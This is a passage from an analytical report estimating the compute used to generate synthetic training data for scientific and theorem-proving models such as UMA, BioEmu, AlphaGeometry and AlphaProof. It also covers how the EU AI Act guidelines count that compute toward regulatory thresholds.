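2. It works out the forces that this density would exert on each electron.
3. It solves for the orbitals, the wave patterns the electrons would then occupy, and adds them up to get a new density.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the density stops changing, then calculates the energy and the forces on the atoms.

Part of the energy comes from the way electrons avoid each other. Nobody knows a usable exact formula for this part, so chemists choose an approximate one, called a functional. They also choose a basis set, the collection of simple functions from which the program builds the orbitals. The functional and basis set together make up the level of theory, and better levels usually take more compute.

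DFT compute grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system twice as large takes about eight times as long. In practice the increase can be smaller. *Autonomous thermodynamically informed database generation for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2025) reports 13.5 CPU-hours for 8 magnesium atoms and 70 for 16, a factor of about five.

Molecular dynamics uses the forces to move the atoms through time. At each step, the program divides the force on each atom by the atom's mass to get its acceleration, moves the atoms and calculates the forces again. The steps have to be short enough to follow the fastest vibrations. Chanussot, Das and colleagues (2020) used steps of 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) in *The Open Catalyst 2020 (OC20) Dataset and Community Challenges*. At that step length, one nanosecond takes 500,000 steps. If every step needs its own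 DFT calculation, simulating even a nanosecond is impractical for most systems.

A machine-learning interatomic potential is a network that takes the positions of atoms and predicts the energy and forces that DFT would give. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025) explain in *UMA* that such a network reduces hours of computation to less than a second, and that its compute grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. But it must first be trained to reproduce a large number of DFT results.

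### Converting 6.6 billion core-hours

OMol25 contains over 140 million DFT calculations on systems of 2 to 350 atoms, including pieces of proteins and DNA, battery electrolytes and metal complexes. Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025) say in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* that they chose the best settings their computing resources allowed. Their functional, ωB97M-V, is among the most accurate available, and the only functionals that are consistently more accurate require too much compute to use at this scale. Their basis set, def2-TZVPD, includes the spread-out functions that negatively charged molecules need.

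Nearly all the calculations ran in Meta's private cloud, on servers that would otherwise have been idle. The total compute equals 750,000 cores running for a year, or about 45 core-hours per calculation. If that total covers only the first release, which had about 100 million calculations, the average is over 60 core-hours.

At an assumed speed of 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per core,

6.6 × 10⁹ core-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s ≈ 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP

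The magnesium study used 2.25 GHz processors. At 16 operations per cycle, each core peaks at 3.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so the assumed speed is 28% of that peak. The mid-range conversion used for AlphaStar and AlphaFold gives 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the low and high conversions give 6 × 10²² and 1.1 × 10²⁴.

An H100 at 40% of its 16-bit peak could perform 2.4 × 10²³ operations in about 170,000 hours, which is close to the GPU time Meta spent training one of the UMA models. At 5 cents per core-hour, however, OMol25 would have cost $330 million, compared with about $260,000 for that UMA model at $2 per GPU-hour. Meta's actual extra cost was probably far below $330 million because it used servers it already had, which would otherwise have been idle.

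### Training compute for UMA and DPA4

Meta trained the UMA models on OMol25 and four other simulated datasets, which together contain 459 million examples. It repeated some datasets more often than others. Based on Meta's published sampling ratios and average molecule sizes, OMol25 supplied about 30% of the atoms in training.

UMA-M, the medium-sized model, trained in two stages. In the first, the network learned to predict forces directly, using 16-bit arithmetic on 128 GPUs for 14 days. In the second, it predicted only the energy, and the program derived the forces from how the energy changes when the atoms move. Deriving forces this way makes simulations conserve energy, but it needs an extra backward pass and 32-bit arithmetic. The second stage took another 14 days on 256 GPUs. Together, the two stages used 129,024 GPU-hours.

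The usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens doesn't work here, even with atoms in place of tokens. UMA passes information between neighbouring atoms and applies the same weights to every pair of neighbours. Wood and colleagues calculate 9 FLOP per parameter per pair, or 270 per atom with 30 neighbours, and checked the approximation by counting operations in the model's code. UMA-M has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for any one structure, so

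first stage ≈ 270 × 5 × 10⁷ parameters × 2.08 million batches × 44,000 atoms ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

If each atom has 50 neighbours in the second stage and the extra backward pass doubles the work, that stage adds 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The total is then about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the generation ratio is about 100.

Counting operations directly is more reliable than estimating them from the hardware. At 40% utilisation, 129,024 GPU-hours would be 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the ratio would be only 1.3. But 40% is typical of language models, and the layer count implies that the first stage of UMA-M ran at less than 1% of the GPUs' 16-bit peak. The GPU-hours are a better guide to how many machines Meta needed.

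The largest model, UMA-L, uses all 700 million of its parameters for every structure. The same factor of 270 gives 2.1 × 10²² FLOP for its first stage, consistent with the developers' planning estimate of order 10²² for pre-training. UMA-L's ratio is about 11, or about 8 if Meta trained it on the preview version of OMol25, which contains about 70% of the data. Meta used this preview for the first UMA models because the remaining calculations were still running.

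These ratios leave out the simulations behind the other four datasets, so they understate UMA's full generation compute. *DPA4* (2026), a paper on a newer series of models, allows a cleaner comparison because it reports training runs on OMol25 alone. The smallest run took 186 H100-equivalent GPU-hours and the largest took 8,829.

| Model | GPU-hours | Gradient updates (FLOP) | OMol25 simulation divided by updates |
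|---|---|---|---|
| UMA-M | 129,024 | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 100 |
| UMA-L | 95,232 | 2.1 × 10²² | 11 |
| DPA4-Nano | 186 | at most 2.7 × 10²⁰ | at least 890 |
| DPA4-Pro | 8,829 | at most 1.3 × 10²² | at least 19 |

The DPA4 rows use 40% utilisation, which is probably much too high for this kind of network. All four ratios use 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP for the simulation, so they would be about four times lower with the low core-hour conversion and almost five times higher with the high one.

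A developer can greatly reduce the ratio by simulating less. Levine and colleagues also trained models on a subset of 4 million calculations, about 4% of the first release. For one small model, this raised the average energy error on unfamiliar compositions from 2.15 to 3.25 kcal/mol. The same model did almost as well with the subset at estimating how much a drug molecule has to strain to fit its target (0.13 against 0.11 kcal/mol). For some uses, therefore, most of the simulation compute improved accuracy very little.

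### From Open Catalyst 2020 to OMol25

Meta's earlier datasets contain similar numbers of calculations but probably took much less compute. Open Catalyst 2020 (OC20), which covers small molecules on catalyst surfaces, consists of 1.28 million relaxations. Each relaxation uses DFT to compute the forces on the atoms and moves the atoms along those forces until they settle. This takes about 200 calculations per relaxation, for a total of about 265 million.

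Chanussot and colleagues allowed each relaxation up to 144 hours on 12 cores. Meta's *Facebook and Carnegie Mellon launch the Open Catalyst Project* reports that each one actually took 12 to 72 hours. If every relaxation used 12 cores, the total was between 0.18 and 1.1 billion core-hours, or 0.7 to 4.2 core-hours per calculation. This estimate excludes failed relaxations and about 94 million calculations on atoms that the researchers had heated or randomly displaced.

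| Dataset | DFT calculations | Typical size | Functional | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Catalyst 2020 | 265 million | about 77 atoms | RPBE | 0.2–1.1 billion (estimate) |
| Open Materials 2024 | 118 million | mostly under 20 atoms | PBE | – |
| Open Molecules 2025 | over 140 million | about 50 atoms | ωB97M-V | 6.6 billion |

OMol25 has about half as many calculations as OC20 but took 6 to 36 times as much processor time because it used a more demanding level of theory. The number of examples in a simulated dataset is therefore a poor guide to the compute used to produce it.

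The compute used for Open Materials 2024 (OMat24), a dataset of inorganic crystals, is harder to estimate. It should have needed much less compute than OMol25 because its structures are small and its functional is simpler. But the compute per calculation in other projects ranges from 0.7 core-hours for OC20 to 70 for the magnesium study, which would put OMat24's total anywhere between 80 million and 8 billion core-hours.

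Both newer datasets also used trained models to choose what to simulate. In *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models*, Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues (2024) describe generating 500 distorted versions of a crystal, predicting their energies with a network and running DFT on five of them. Levine and colleagues trained three networks on about half of their data in three areas of chemistry and ran molecular dynamics with them, partly to find structures that the networks handled badly. This resembles active learning, which *Training Compute Thresholds* would count as model-dependent data. But the networks only affected the choice of structures, and the data is reusable because the energies and forces come from DFT and are equally correct for any other model.

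### BioEmu and 200 milliseconds of protein motion

AlphaFold usually gives one shape for a protein, but many proteins move between several. BioEmu, a model from Microsoft, generates a sample of the shapes a protein takes and shows how common each one is. Noé's *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with BioEmu*, a summary of the work, reports that the model learned from over 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics simulation, together with static structures and laboratory measurements of protein stability.

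Simulations this long can't use DFT, so they use classical force fields, which treat bonds roughly as springs and add simple formulas for the attraction between atoms. Simulating 200 milliseconds at 2 femtoseconds per step still takes 10¹⁴ steps. Assuming each GPU simulates 500 nanoseconds a day, the simulations would take 400,000 GPU-days, or 9.6 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $19 million.

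The operations are even less certain. A small protein in water might have 30,000 atoms, and each might need 10,000 operations per step. These assumed values give

10¹⁴ × 30,000 × 10,000 = 3 × 10²² FLOP

which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. BioEmu's generation ratio would be above 10 if its training took less than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 2,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation.

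The 200 milliseconds is a single total that doesn't separate the simulation Microsoft ran for this model from simulation that already existed. The difference matters for measuring Microsoft's resources but not for explaining the model's abilities. A count of operations would also leave out the laboratory work behind the static structures and stability measurements, which may have taken years.

### Dividing the cost among models

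The first argument against counting simulation compute is that the data is public. Meta released OMol25 under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit. Levine and colleagues report results for ten models trained on the full data, and *DPA4* adds at least five. *ILMlip* (2026) describes five more trained on single GPUs, and *Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials* (2026) also uses the full first release. OMat24 is used at least as widely. According to Barroso-Luque and colleagues, every top model on the main public ranking for materials has used it since its release.

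Counting the whole simulation towards each of 20 models would give a total of 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although the processors performed only 2.4 × 10²³. Dividing it equally avoids this overcounting. Each model's share would be 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and a ratio of R would fall to R/20.

Another method divides the simulation in proportion to each model's gradient updates. Suppose the updates for all 20 models add up to 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. The simulation is five times as large, so each model's total becomes six times its own updates. For the smallest and largest DPA4 models, using the upper estimates for their updates, the methods give:

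| Method | DPA4-Nano (FLOP) | DPA4-Pro (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient updates only | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Full simulation added | 2.4 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Equal shares among 20 models | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²² |
| Shares in proportion to updates | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 7.8 × 10²² |

If the simulation compute is divided equally among the models that use the data, nearly all of the compute counted for DPA4-Nano is simulation that its developers never ran. They could also reduce every model's share by training hundreds of tiny models. Dividing the simulation compute in proportion to each model's training compute prevents this, but it requires an estimate of training compute for every model that uses the data.

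Neither method gives a stable figure. When Meta trained its first model on OMol25, the model's share was the full 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Once twenty models had been trained on the data, an equal share was only 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, although the first model had not changed. A compute threshold has to be applied on the day of training, when nobody knows how many other models will be trained on the data. Exempting public synthetic data avoids the problem by setting every share to zero.

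Some models also use only part of the data. *Zatom-2* (2026) describes a model for generating new molecules and materials that uses a 4-million-example subset of OMol25. If those calculations took the average amount of compute, they account for about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Assigning this model a share of the compute for the other 137 million calculations would make little sense.

OMol25 is shared, which is a good reason to leave its compute out of another group's total but a weaker reason to leave it out of Meta's, since Meta ran nearly all the simulations and trained UMA on the results. This reason also doesn't apply to the earlier private materials datasets, which Barroso-Luque and colleagues note that other researchers could neither build on nor replicate.

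### Repaying the cost with later simulations

Noé argues that BioEmu "amortizes the cost" of simulation, meaning that it spreads a large initial computation over many later uses. *Training machine-learning potentials for crystal structure prediction using disordered structures* (2020) gives a smaller example, a search for stable crystals over many generations of candidates. On one computer cluster, generating the training set took a couple of days and training the network took half a day. The search then completed 120 generations in one day using the network, whereas with DFT it would have completed only 10 to 20 in the whole three to four days.

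The network therefore saved as much computing time as its preparation took after roughly 7 to 15 generations. For a search of 1,000 generations, the researchers expect it to be up to 30 times faster, including the computing time spent on the training data. The trained network is about 1,000 times faster per atom, so its speed after training alone would greatly overstate the saving.

By the same reasoning, the compute spent on OMol25 seems to be recovered very quickly. The smallest UMA model, UMA-S, can calculate the forces on 100 atoms 44 times per second on one H100. At that rate, it would make as many predictions in about 38 days as OMol25 has DFT calculations. BioEmu can generate thousands of independent protein shapes per hour on a single GPU. Assuming each shape would otherwise need a microsecond of molecular dynamics, 200,000 shapes would replace as much simulation as the 200 milliseconds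 used for training, and BioEmu could produce them in at most 200 hours.

This calculation overstates the saving, because most of the simulations it counts as replaced would never have been run. UMA-S simulates 1,000 atoms at 16 steps per second. By the cubic rule, one DFT calculation at OMol25's level of theory would take about 360,000 core-hours for a system of that size, so one GPU would save 75 times the compute used to generate the entire dataset every day. But chemists would have used a simpler functional, a classical force field or a smaller system instead, and the real saving is the compute that alternative would have taken. Faster simulation may also lead chemists to run far more of it, so total compute could rise.

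The predictions also have to be accurate enough to use. UMA-M's average error is below 0.1 kcal/mol when comparing shapes of the same molecule, within the usual standard of about 1 kcal/mol. The error rises to 3.15 kcal/mol for adding or removing an electron and 7.73 kcal/mol for comparing different arrangements of electron spin, so chemists will still need DFT for these. Noé puts BioEmu's accuracy for relative free energies at 1 kcal/mol. At room temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted ratio between two shapes by a factor of about five.

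Long simulations can also fail partway through. *UniFFBench* (2025) tested general-purpose force models against experimental measurements and found that their raw speeds differed by a factor of only four, but their practical efficiency, which also accounts for how many simulations finished, differed by a factor of over 53. An estimate based on speed alone can therefore greatly overstate how quickly an unreliable model saves as much compute as was spent creating it.

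Even if a model saves compute later, that doesn't reduce the compute used to build it. The savings are a reason to think the simulations were worth running, just as a good Go player may be worth the self-play that produced it. A funding agency deciding whether to pay for another OMol25 should subtract the later savings from the cost, but someone estimating how much compute a developer used to build UMA should leave them out.

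## AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof: synthetic theorems and search at the time of use

At its largest setting, AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving program, used more chip time on a test of 258 olympiad problems than in its main training phase. It averaged 500 TPU-days per problem (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), or 129,000 for the whole test, compared with 80,000 for training. AlphaGeometry, an earlier DeepMind program for geometry, used more computing before its test than during it. Generating its practice problems took 7.2 million processor-hours, while solving a test problem took a few hundred.

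Theorem proving suits both synthetic data generation and search because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. A program can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works, and any proof that passes can become a training example without a person reading it.

### Geometry problems from random diagrams

Very few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can check. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how AlphaGeometry avoided the need for them. The program combines a language model with a symbolic engine, which applies fixed geometric rules and solves equations for angles, ratios and lengths until nothing new follows. The engine usually finishes within seconds or minutes, but it can't add new points to a diagram, which hard olympiad problems often require.

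For example, the problem might be to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle with AB = AC. If D is the midpoint of BC, the triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles match. The engine can complete this argument once the language model suggests adding D.

DeepMind generated the training examples for this job by working backwards:

1. A program drew a random diagram by adding points and lines one at a time.
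2. The symbolic engine derived every statement it could about the diagram.
3. For each statement, the program traced back through the derivation to find the premises and steps it needed.
4. If the proof used a point that the statement itself didn't need, the program moved that point from the problem to the solution.

A random diagram might contain the triangle above with D already drawn. The proof that the angles are equal uses D, but D isn't in the statement. The training example therefore gives only the triangle, and "construct the midpoint D" becomes part of the solution.

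DeepMind ran this process on 100,000 CPU workers for 72 hours, starting from nearly a billion random sets of premises. It produced about 500 million examples, of which 100 million were unique. Only 9 million of these included an added point, which works out to about 48 minutes of processor time for each one. The other 91 million were still useful, since a model trained without them solved 21 of the 30 test problems, four fewer than the full system.

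### AlphaGeometry's generation ratio

If each worker was one core, the mid-range conversion gives 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for data generation. As with game engines, the true number of floating-point operations is probably lower, because much of the work is matching rules to statements.

The language model has 151 million parameters, and DeepMind trained it on 16 third-generation TPU chips with 32 cores. Each core processed 16 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens per update. Over 11 million updates, that gives

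6 × 1.51 × 10⁸ × 32 × 16 × 1,024 × 1.1 × 10⁷ ≈ 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is an upper estimate because it assumes every sequence was full. The generation ratio is about 0.07, or between 0.01 and 0.23 with the low and high core-hour conversions. At 5 cents per core-hour, generating the data cost $360,000, while training for 90 days on the TPUs (the time needed at 40% utilisation) would cost about $69,000 at the $8 per device-hour used earlier. As with AlphaFold 2's alignments, generating the data probably took less arithmetic than training but cost more.

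The data would also be just as valid for training a different language model, because the symbolic engine that generates it doesn't use one.

### Less data or less search

To solve a new problem, AlphaGeometry's engine first derives what it can. If that isn't enough, the language model adds new points and the engine runs again. The program keeps the 512 most promising sets of constructions (the beam) and continues for up to 16 rounds.

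| Setting | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with human-designed rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, full data and search | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry, 20% of the training data | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, beam of 8 instead of 512 | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, 2 rounds instead of 16 | 21 |

AlphaGeometry solved four fewer problems when it was trained on a fifth of the data, and also four fewer when the beam size was cut to a sixty-fourth. On this test, therefore, most of the data generation and most of the search went into solving the last four problems. Trinh and colleagues didn't report reducing both at once, and the test has only 30 problems, so a difference of one or two means little.

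DeepMind ran the human-designed rules on 250 workers for up to 1.5 hours per problem, or 375 worker-hours, to give them about as much compute as AlphaGeometry. At that rate, AlphaGeometry would have to attempt about 19,000 problems before its search used as much processor time as generating its training data.

Gold medallists solved an average of 25.9 of the same 30 problems, according to *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024). The paper also reports that combining the symbolic engine with an algebraic method from the 1970s reached roughly the level of a silver medallist without a trained network. Some of AlphaGeometry's gains from synthetic data were therefore possible without that data.

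The test set contains only problems that AlphaGeometry's input language can express. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry solved 54% of all olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Its successor, AlphaGeometry2, solved 84%, using a broader input language, better synthetic data and several search trees that share results.

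### Translating a million problems into Lean

AlphaProof works on problems in algebra, number theory and other fields, and writes its proofs in Lean, a general proof language. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the list of goals that remain to be proved, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats proving a theorem as a game in which the position is the list of remaining goals, the moves are tactics, and the program wins by proving every goal.

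Training a prover requires many different starting problems, unlike Go, where every game starts from the same empty board. People have written few such problems in Lean, so DeepMind fine-tuned its language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate them from ordinary language. This turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements, with multiple versions of each problem.

Many of the translations were wrong. On a test of 50 olympiad problems, the model's first attempt was correct 60% of the time. But a mistranslated statement is still either true or false, so AlphaProof could practise on it. AlphaProof spent half its attempts trying to disprove statements rather than prove them.

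The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days over the course of the project, or nearly two minutes of chip time per statement. It used more TPU time than the main training phase, although it produced only statements without proofs.

### The search for proofs

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. DeepMind first trained it on code and mathematical text, then for about 10 TPU-days on human-written Lean proofs. The network reads the open goals, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search much like AlphaZero's uses these outputs to decide which tactics to explore, with two main changes:

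- The program keeps one tree for the whole proof. A Go player has to commit to a move before the opponent replies, but a prover can return to any earlier position.
- A tactic may split a goal into several parts that all need proof. The search then favours the part that looks hardest, and the estimate for the whole goal is the length of its longest branch. If two parts need 3 and 7 more steps, the estimate is 7.

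During the main training phase, the budget for each attempt started at 250 simulations and rose by 17% for each recent failure on the same problem, up to a limit of 16,000. Only successful proofs and disproofs became training data, so every failed search counts towards generation compute without producing an example.

Hubert and colleagues also list the network's layer sizes and training settings, which allow a rough count of the gradient updates. The part that reads goals has about 1.2 billion parameters, and the part that writes tactics about 2 billion. If each example had 1,024 tokens of input and 64 of output, 1 million updates on 4,096 examples each took

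6 × (1.2 × 10⁹ × 1,024 + 2 × 10⁹ × 64) × 4,096 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.3 × 10²² FLOP

At 40% utilisation on sixth-generation TPUs, which peak at about 9.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the updates would take around 1,000 of the 80,000 TPU-days. Search and waiting took the rest, nearly 80 times as much chip time. At 10% utilisation, the ratio would be about 18. Including the translation raises the ratio at 40% utilisation to about 180. The published budget covers only TPUs, so these ratios leave out the ordinary processors that ran Lean.

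The initial training on code and text took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the same method, more than the later updates. Including it brings the gradient updates to roughly 4,900 TPU-days at 40% utilisation and lowers the ratio to 37.

### Training on a single problem

When a long search fails, AlphaProof can train further on the problem itself. Gemini and a set of simple programs write hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. A copy of the trained network then repeats the earlier learning loop, practising on the target problem and its variants. By proving an easier variant, the network may learn a technique that it also needs for the target. Once AlphaProof proves the target, it stops working on that target's variants.

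DeepMind used this method at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of them after two to three days of training on each. One of the three was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. For problems that required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini first generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof disproved as many of the wrong ones as it could. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, so the two systems together solved four of the six problems (Google DeepMind, 2024) and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold.

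This last step is hard to classify as training or use. AlphaZero's search during a match is plainly use, because its weights stay fixed. AlphaProof's weights change during this step, and its published settings list 2.5 million updates for it, compared with 1 million in main training. But the purpose is to answer a question someone has already asked, and the next set of targets starts again from the general network. Under Erben and colleagues' distinction between use-time search and search inside a training loop, this step is both.

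The benchmark tests make the classification even harder, because DeepMind trained on many targets in the same run. The olympiad set took 129,000 TPU-days, more than the whole main phase of training, but this adds to AlphaProof's training total only if it counts as training rather than use. Each adapted network could also be treated as a separate model, but there is no natural way to divide the compute of a shared run between problems.

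### What more search buys

| Method | TPU time per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

These figures from Hubert and colleagues exclude the initial training. The Putnam is an American competition for undergraduates. Compute per problem rises 360,000-fold from the first row to the last. Across this range, each tenfold increase adds 4 to 5 percentage points to accuracy on the IMO problems. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) derive the same pattern for language models, with accuracy rising by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor.

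The table doesn't show that training on variants is better than searching with the same compute. The tree search stops at 12 TPU-hours, a hundredth of the smallest budget for training on variants. If search had kept improving at the same rate, it would have solved about 52% of the IMO problems at 50 TPU-days and 56% at 500, about two points less than training on variants at each budget. On the Putnam problems, it would have been ahead at 50 TPU-days and behind at 500. Search may well level off before then, in which case more of the gain is due to training on variants.

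More general training reduces the search needed for each problem, and search can replace that training only up to a point. AlphaProof's final network solved about 30% of the past IMO problems with only 300 simulations, while networks from earlier in training solved fewer even with far more search.

Where more training and longer search can replace each other, the better choice depends on the number of problems. Suppose another 80,000 TPU-days of training made a 2-minute search as good as a 12-hour one. This would save about half a TPU-day per problem, so it would take about 160,000 problems to recover the compute spent on training. For six olympiad problems, searching longer uses much less compute. A limit on training compute alone would still allow longer searches, and some treaty proposals also limit inference speed.

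Evidence from smaller provers is less clear. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's feedback on individual tactics during training, and its model came within about one percentage point of a search-based prover on a set of school competition problems. But the comparison allowed 64 attempts per problem, which is itself a form of search. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Cohen and Giunchiglia, 2026) uses machine-made variants in ordinary training instead of making them for each target. Its 32-billion-parameter model solved 93 of 672 Putnam problems, or 14%, well below AlphaProof's rate on its own selection of Putnam problems.

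### Theorem proving in 2026

General-purpose language models have taken over much of this work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO in July 2025. OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, while AlphaProof had needed days per problem a year earlier.

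*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) connects an existing language model to Lean to write formal proofs, and trains no network of its own. The model edits a proof file, and Lean reports errors after every edit. If the finished proof fails the final check, the model summarises its findings and continues from the current file until it succeeds or reaches a spending limit. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the system solved 670 of 672 Putnam problems in a single run each, and with GPT-5.6 Sol it solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO for about $8 each. AlphaProof's largest budget, 500 TPU-days per problem, would cost $24,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

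Moalla and colleagues also measured how results improve with spending, using 100 formalised research conjectures that mathematicians had already solved. AlphaProof had solved 50 of them.

| Model used in h1 | Spending limit per problem | Solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | under $0.30 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $4.89 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $25 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $150 | 73 |
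| GPT-5.6 Sol | under $9 | 66 |

GPT-5.6 Sol matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's 66 solutions at about a third of the spending limit, which is consistent with AlphaProof's results, where a better-trained network needed less search. This evidence is weaker than AlphaProof's because prices depend on more than the number of operations and the two companies' training methods differ in unknown ways.

How a system searches also affects the cost. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Moalla and colleagues found that one long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, while three separate attempts needed $202 to reach at least that rate. *MerLean-Prover* (2026), which divides the work more rigidly, averaged $118.35 and about two hours for each of the ten graduate-level theorems it proved. With the same language model, h1 proved nine for $43.92 each. Failed attempts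 are expensive in all such systems. In *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026) cut costs by 28.9% with a controller that estimates whether another attempt is worth making.

Specialized provers are still useful. AlphaProof Nexus, which *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes as combining Gemini-based agents with Lean, has solved several open Erdős problems. Its full version, which also uses AlphaProof, solved one problem that h1 failed to solve in all sixteen of its attempts.

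h1 has no training compute of its own, because all its gradient updates took place when other companies trained the language models it uses. All of its own compute goes to search at the time of use, and such searches can be very large. Moalla and colleagues cite work by OpenAI in which about 10,000 agents collaborated for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

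## European and American rules on what counts as training compute

The European Union's AI rules cover only general-purpose models, so a chess program could use ten times the compute at which regulation normally begins without being subject to them. For general-purpose models, the European Commission counts much of the compute developers use to generate training data, including data they throw away. American laws contain barely any mention of this compute. Developers now train language models with methods close to self-play, so the same model can have noticeably different training compute totals under different rules.

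### Which models the European rules cover

The EU AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Developers of such models must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

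The Act gives no test for when a model is general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. An earlier draft proposed 10²² FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the threshold because its examples of models below 10²³ FLOP were built by universities and other non-commercial groups only for research.

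The Commission gives several examples, including a model trained specifically for chess or video games with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is outside the rules because it generates no language or images and can do only one kind of task. A model of weather or physical systems is outside for the same reason. A speech transcription program of that size is also outside, even though it generates text. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero run is above 10²³ operations if search counts and far below if it doesn't, but it would be exempt either way.

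The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August and that they concerned safety, security, copyright and training data summaries.

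The European Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines in 2026. Its official download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives a publication date of 18 July 2025, and a Swedish copy of the page from late August 2026 lists the same documents. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but it describes the same 10²³ threshold as in 2025. Its summary of the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, mentions no change to how developers count compute.

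### What the Commission counts

Under recital 111, an explanatory paragraph in the EU AI Act's preamble, training compute includes the computation for any work meant to make a model more capable before its release. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The European Commission derives from this a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

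For synthetic data that isn't public, developers should count the forward passes that generated it, including those for samples they rejected. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10.

Suppose a language model generates 100 samples of equal length and is then trained once on the 10 that are kept. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so generating the 100 samples takes 200 units of compute and training on the 10 takes 60, for a total of 260. Leaving out the 90 rejected samples would reduce the total to 80.

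The Commission allows developers to leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers, or a parent model whose knowledge the new model learns to copy
- experiments that help only by teaching the developers something, including failed attempts at synthetic data whose results they discard
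- evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model
- repeating calculations to save memory

The line between a rejected sample and a failed experiment isn't always clear. A developer who generates 100 samples and uses none of them counts nothing, which is reasonable because the samples added nothing to the model. But if a developer tries ten ways of generating data and trains only on the output of the tenth, the other nine could be failed experiments or part of a search for good data. If all ten used the same amount of compute, including those nine makes the generation compute ten times larger.

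The exemption for public data can also change a model's legal status without changing the model. A model that used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for gradient updates and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for private data generation has a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the 10²⁵ threshold. If the developer published the data, the total would fall to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under it.

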